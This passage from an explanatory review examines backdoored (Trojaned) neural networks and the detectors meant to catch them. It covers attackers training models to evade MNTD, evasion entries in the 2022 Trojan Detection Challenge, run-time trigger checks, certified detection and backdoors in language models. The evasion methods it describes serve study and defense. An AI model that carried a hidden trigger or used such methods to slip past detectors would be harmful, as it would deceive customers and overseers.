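Sahabandu and colleagues also varied the share of training data that the attacker poisoned from 5% to 50%, and MNTD's AUC stayed below 0.1 throughout. On CIFAR-10 with blending triggers, poisoning 5% of the data gave a success rate of only 62%, although they describe that share as enough for good attack performance. Poisoning 10% raised the rate to 87%, and at 50% the backdoor almost always worked, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.8%. On SpeechCommand with modification triggers, going from 5% to 50% raised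 the success rate from 78% to 99.5% and cut clean accuracy from 76% to 70%.

All of these models were small. The MNIST classifier had two convolutional layers and the CIFAR-10 classifier had four. Even the ordinary Trojaned models classified only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 48% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly. Image classifiers this inaccurate are unlikely to be deployed, so the results leave open how well the attack works on networks accurate enough for practical use. A larger network might have more room to hide a backdoor, but training it against a detector would also take longer. For these small networks, 20 rounds of training the example models and detectors took 46 hours for SpeechCommand, 67 for MNIST and 78 for CIFAR.

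## Evidence from a competition and from later defenses

In the group's own experiments, the same researchers built the attack, chose the detectors and decided how long each side could train. In an open competition in 2022, different people handled the attack and the defense. Other defenses have used information besides a model's outputs on random noise.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, which Rajabi helped organize, was part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 teams made 1,210 submissions. Some teams built Trojaned networks meant to be hard to detect, and others tried to detect networks the organizers had Trojaned.

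Teams in the evasive-Trojans track received 200 clean MNIST networks and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target label. They had to train one Trojaned network per specification, with an attack success rate above 97%, and upload all 200 to a server that ran three detectors. The server trained one detector, MNTD, on part of the submission and on clean networks the team had never seen, then tested it on the rest. The other two were fixed tests, one based on a network's accuracy and the other on how selectively it responds to a particular trigger. A team's score was the highest of the three AUCs, so teams had to evade all three detectors to score well. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the track's official page, teams could submit five times a day during development but only five times in total in the final week, when the server switched to new clean networks.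 This limited how far a team could tune its networks to the scoring.

| Track | Baseline AUCs | Best entry's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive Trojans (lower is better) | 0.941 for standard Trojans, 0.739 for the organizers' own evasive Trojans | 0.493 |
| Detection (higher is better) | 0.737 for Neural Cleanse, 0.634 for MNTD | 0.9998 |
| Final round, detecting evasive Trojans (higher is better) | 0.603 for Neural Cleanse, 0.498 for MNTD | 1.000 |

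The competition's evasion result is stronger than the one in the group's 2024 paper, where an MNTD detector retrained on the finished MNIST models recovered to an AUC of 0.62 or 0.83. The competition's server also trained MNTD on the finished models, but the winning entries reduced it to chance performance. Mazeika and colleagues believed that nobody had completely fooled MNTD under those conditions before. The scores on the two fixed detectors are weaker evidence because the scoring rule rewarded teams for pushing those AUCs below 0.5, and a defender could then have detected the networks by reversing the detectors' verdicts. The organizers found that the winning entries still beat the baselines after accounting for this.

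For the final round, the organizers used one of the three best evasion methods to produce the Trojaned half of 1,000 new MNIST networks. MNTD did no better than guessing, but two teams separated the Trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. One of those two teams and the winner of the detection track used classifiers that analyzed the networks' weights instead of their outputs.

The open contest tested an attack against detectors that its makers had not foreseen, whereas the 2024 attackers chose the four detectors they faced. It also gave the detection teams 1,000 labeled networks to learn from, an advantage most customers lack. The evasion teams had little reason to disguise their weights, because their score depended on other signs. The contest ended before anyone could train new networks against the winning detectors, so it does not show that reading the weights would work against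 an attacker who expected it.

### Keeping part of the detector random and secret

In 2019, MNTD's developers had countered adaptive attackers with a robust variant of the detector, whose meta-classifier has random parameters that the defender keeps secret. The defender can change these parameters quickly by training a new meta-classifier with the same shadow models. For MNIST, Xu and colleagues needed about 14 hours to train the 4,096 shadow models but only about two minutes to train a meta-classifier.

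The robust variant's AUC averaged 0.96 against ordinary Trojaned models and 0.89 against adaptive ones across the nine combinations of task and attack. The attack lowered its AUC in all nine cases. The variant did worst on CIFAR-10 with blending triggers, where its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Xu and colleagues' statement that training for evasion sometimes made a model easier to detect is true only in comparison with the standard detector's scores on ordinary models.

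The attacker in this test trained against one random detector, hoping the result would also fool the defender's. A harder test would use an attacker who trained against many random detectors, or who alternated with a detector for 20 rounds as in the 2024 experiments.

In the 2024 paper, Sahabandu and colleagues write that current output-based detectors, including MNTD, assume attackers who are "static" and do not know the detection method. This is wrong about MNTD, as its developers' own tests show. The 2024 experiments used only the standard version of MNTD, so they don't show whether the group's attack can defeat the robust version.

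### Looking at hidden layers and weights

In July 2022, Sahabandu and colleagues suggested comparing a suspect model's hidden layers with those of a clean model that gives similar final outputs. However, an attacker can train against a detector that reads hidden layers, as Tan and Shokri had done. Sahabandu and colleagues also proposed looking for detectors that work against many ways of training Trojaned models. The 2024 paper ends with a narrower call for new output-based detectors. Its proof implies that these would work only if they used different probes or if the attacker matched the clean model's outputs imperfectly.

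The competition's winners had already shown that weights can be informative. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) turned this into a simple general method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They measured how well each weight separated known clean models from known Trojaned ones, then trained a linear classifier on the 1,000 most informative weights. For models that came from a common pretrained network, they first subtracted that network's weights, which left only the changes from later training. For models that started from different random weights, they sorted the values within each layer, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

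They tested the method in TrojAI, a US government program that runs its own detection contests. One configuration reached AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six rounds, which covered object detection, image recognition, question answering and reinforcement learning. Its AUC was 0.52 in the remaining round, where the test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. Another team reached 0.93 in that round, so another method could detect the backdoors. On networks from the 2022 challenge, sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs.

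The method generally needs about 50 example models with the same architecture as the suspect model, and it cannot examine a model whose supplier withholds the weights. Huster and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who trained a network to keep its weights inconspicuous. They suspect that a network with much more capacity than its task requires can hide a backdoor better. Sahabandu and colleagues made a similar argument from the attacker's side, so a customer may be safer with a model no larger than the task needs.

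### Checking inputs at run time

A defender can also deploy a model that may be Trojaned and try to detect triggers in its inputs. *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) does this by using the observation that an input with a trigger usually lies farther than a clean input from the model's decision boundary, the border in input space where the predicted class changes. A triggered input therefore usually needs more added noise before its label changes.

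For each input, MDTD estimates δ, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. It can do this using the model's weights or, with a different search method, using only the model's outputs. The user has already measured δ on a few hundred clean inputs and calculated its mean μ and standard deviation σ. MDTD rejects the new input if |δ − μ| > ασ. If δ is normally distributed across clean inputs, α = 1.44 should reject about 15% of them, the target rate in the tests on graphs and speech.

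The researchers score each detector by the harmonic mean of the share of triggered inputs it catches and the share of clean inputs it accepts. They call this score F1, although that name usually refers to a combination of precision and recall. Across five image datasets and six kinds of trigger, MDTD with the iterative search scored at least 0.74 in 28 of 30 combinations. Its lowest score, 0.08, was for a white-square trigger on pictures of flowers, and the researchers point out that some of the flowers are white. The best of MDTD's three versions beat all four rival methods in only 20 of the 30 combinations, although the researchers write that MDTD had the highest score in almost all cases. A detector based on image frequencies did better than MDTD on every trigger in a dataset of house numbers.

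False alarms could be a bigger obstacle in practice. On spoken commands, MDTD detected about four in five triggered recordings but also rejected more than one in five clean ones.

Rajabi and colleagues tested MDTD against attackers who knew how it worked. One attacker trained the model to keep clean CIFAR-10 images farther from the boundary. The stronger version of this attack reduced MDTD's scores to between 0.42 and 0.85, but it also cut clean accuracy from about 81% to 40% or less, which a customer would notice. Another attacker trained the model to keep triggered images closer to the boundary. The researchers dismiss this attack as impractical because it made the backdoor work less often.

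Their results for the white-square trigger do not support that conclusion. In the milder version of the second attack, MDTD's score fell to 0.16, while clean accuracy was still 80% and the trigger still worked 71% of the time. If MDTD was rejecting about 15% of clean images, a score of 0.16 means it caught only about 9% of triggered ones. Many attackers could accept a 71% success rate, especially if they can try more than once. MDTD did better against the other five triggers, scoring between 0.69 and 0.93.

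The 2024 attack and MDTD also address different stages. Sahabandu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that look for triggered inputs, so their results against MNTD don't show whether the attack would evade run-time checks.

### Guaranteed detection

In *CBD* (2023), Xiang, Xiong and Bo Li presented what they describe as the first certified backdoor detector. It is guaranteed to flag a backdoored model if a specified mathematical condition holds. Bo Li also worked on MNTD.

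CBD takes one image from each of the K classes and makes many noisy copies of it. It records how often the model assigns the copies to each class, averages these shares over the K images, and uses the largest average as the model's score. If the noise is moderate, a clean model mostly assigns the copies to their original classes, so the score stays near 1/K. If a model has a backdoor with a small trigger that still works under noise, it assigns more of each image's noisy copies to the target class, which raises that class's average. To set the threshold, the defender trains some clean shadow models on a small dataset and flags a suspect model that scores higher than nearly all of them.

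Let Δ be the largest distance that the trigger moves any of the K images, and π the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still receive the target label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and s the threshold score. CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, for example, a trigger that survives noise in 95% of copies is certain to be caught if Δ is below 1.64. If it survives in only 70% of copies, the limit falls to 0.52.

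The condition does not depend on how the attacker trained the model, so it also covers an attacker who trained the model specifically to evade CBD. To escape the guarantee, the attacker must use a larger trigger or one that noise disrupts more easily. But the customer cannot calculate Δ or π without knowing the trigger. A model that passes the test may still contain a backdoor outside the guaranteed range.

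For random triggers with Δ of at most 0.75, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers, and 40% on a harder dataset with more classes. It covered far fewer attacks that used the familiar square triggers, which change an image more. In its most sensitive setting, which discards the highest 20% of shadow-model scores as outliers, CBD detected 75% of the square-trigger attacks on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee covered only 25%. CBD also wrongly flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models in that setting.

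The guarantee also excludes backdoors with several triggers or target classes, so it does not cover the all-to-all attack that Rajabi's group used. Xiang and colleagues found that CBD could neither detect nor certify WaNet, an attack with subtle triggers that differ from image to image. However, adding noise to the inputs often stopped those triggers from working. Their main experiments did not include an attacker who trained against CBD, so they do not show how easily such an attacker could create a backdoor outside the guaranteed range.

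### Reconstructing triggers with an image generator

The pixel search that Neural Cleanse and its successors use often finds adversarial noise, a pattern that would fool a clean model too, instead of a trigger. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps. At each step, the suspect classifier's gradients steer the image away from one class and toward another. The method then adds the finished pattern to other images of the first class and measures how far the predictions shift. A large shift suggests a backdoor. The search can cover every pair of classes, so it does not require the attacker to have chosen a single target.

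Mirzaei and colleagues describe the reconstruction as data-free, although the scoring step still uses some held-out images. On a benchmark of 11 attacks and three image datasets, DISTIL classified between 81% and 95% of models correctly. It reached 82% to 86% on WaNet, which CBD could not detect. Its accuracy was 78% to 85% in six TrojAI rounds, and an older method, K-Arm, did better in three of them. For models that locate objects in images, its accuracy was 64%, against 54% for the best competing method.

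These figures come from standard benchmark attacks, whose makers did not train them against DISTIL. They show that DISTIL handles a wide range of triggers, but not that it would resist an adaptive attacker.

### Language models

Most of these results come from small classifiers of images, speech or graphs. The organizers of the 2022 challenge left out language models because researchers had not yet explored hard-to-detect Trojans for them. Rajabi and colleagues described applying MDTD to text as an open problem.

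The existing evidence concerns fairly small models. The robust version of MNTD had an AUC of 0.95 against adaptive attacks on a film review classifier. Huster and colleagues reached 0.97 in a TrojAI round on question answering, but their average AUC in an earlier, more varied language round was 0.77, even after they added the released test models to the training data. That round combined three tasks with three architectures (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Electra), which left only about 23 training models for each combination. On question answering, their method did worse on RoBERTa than on the two less complex models, which fits their suspicion about spare capacity.

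These models label a text or pick out part of it, while a chatbot writes open-ended answers. A chatbot has no direct equivalent of the short list of class probabilities that MNTD uses or the distance to a decision boundary that MDTD uses. The weight-based method could in principle examine a chatbot, but to train it, the defender would need dozens of clean and Trojaned models with the same architecture.
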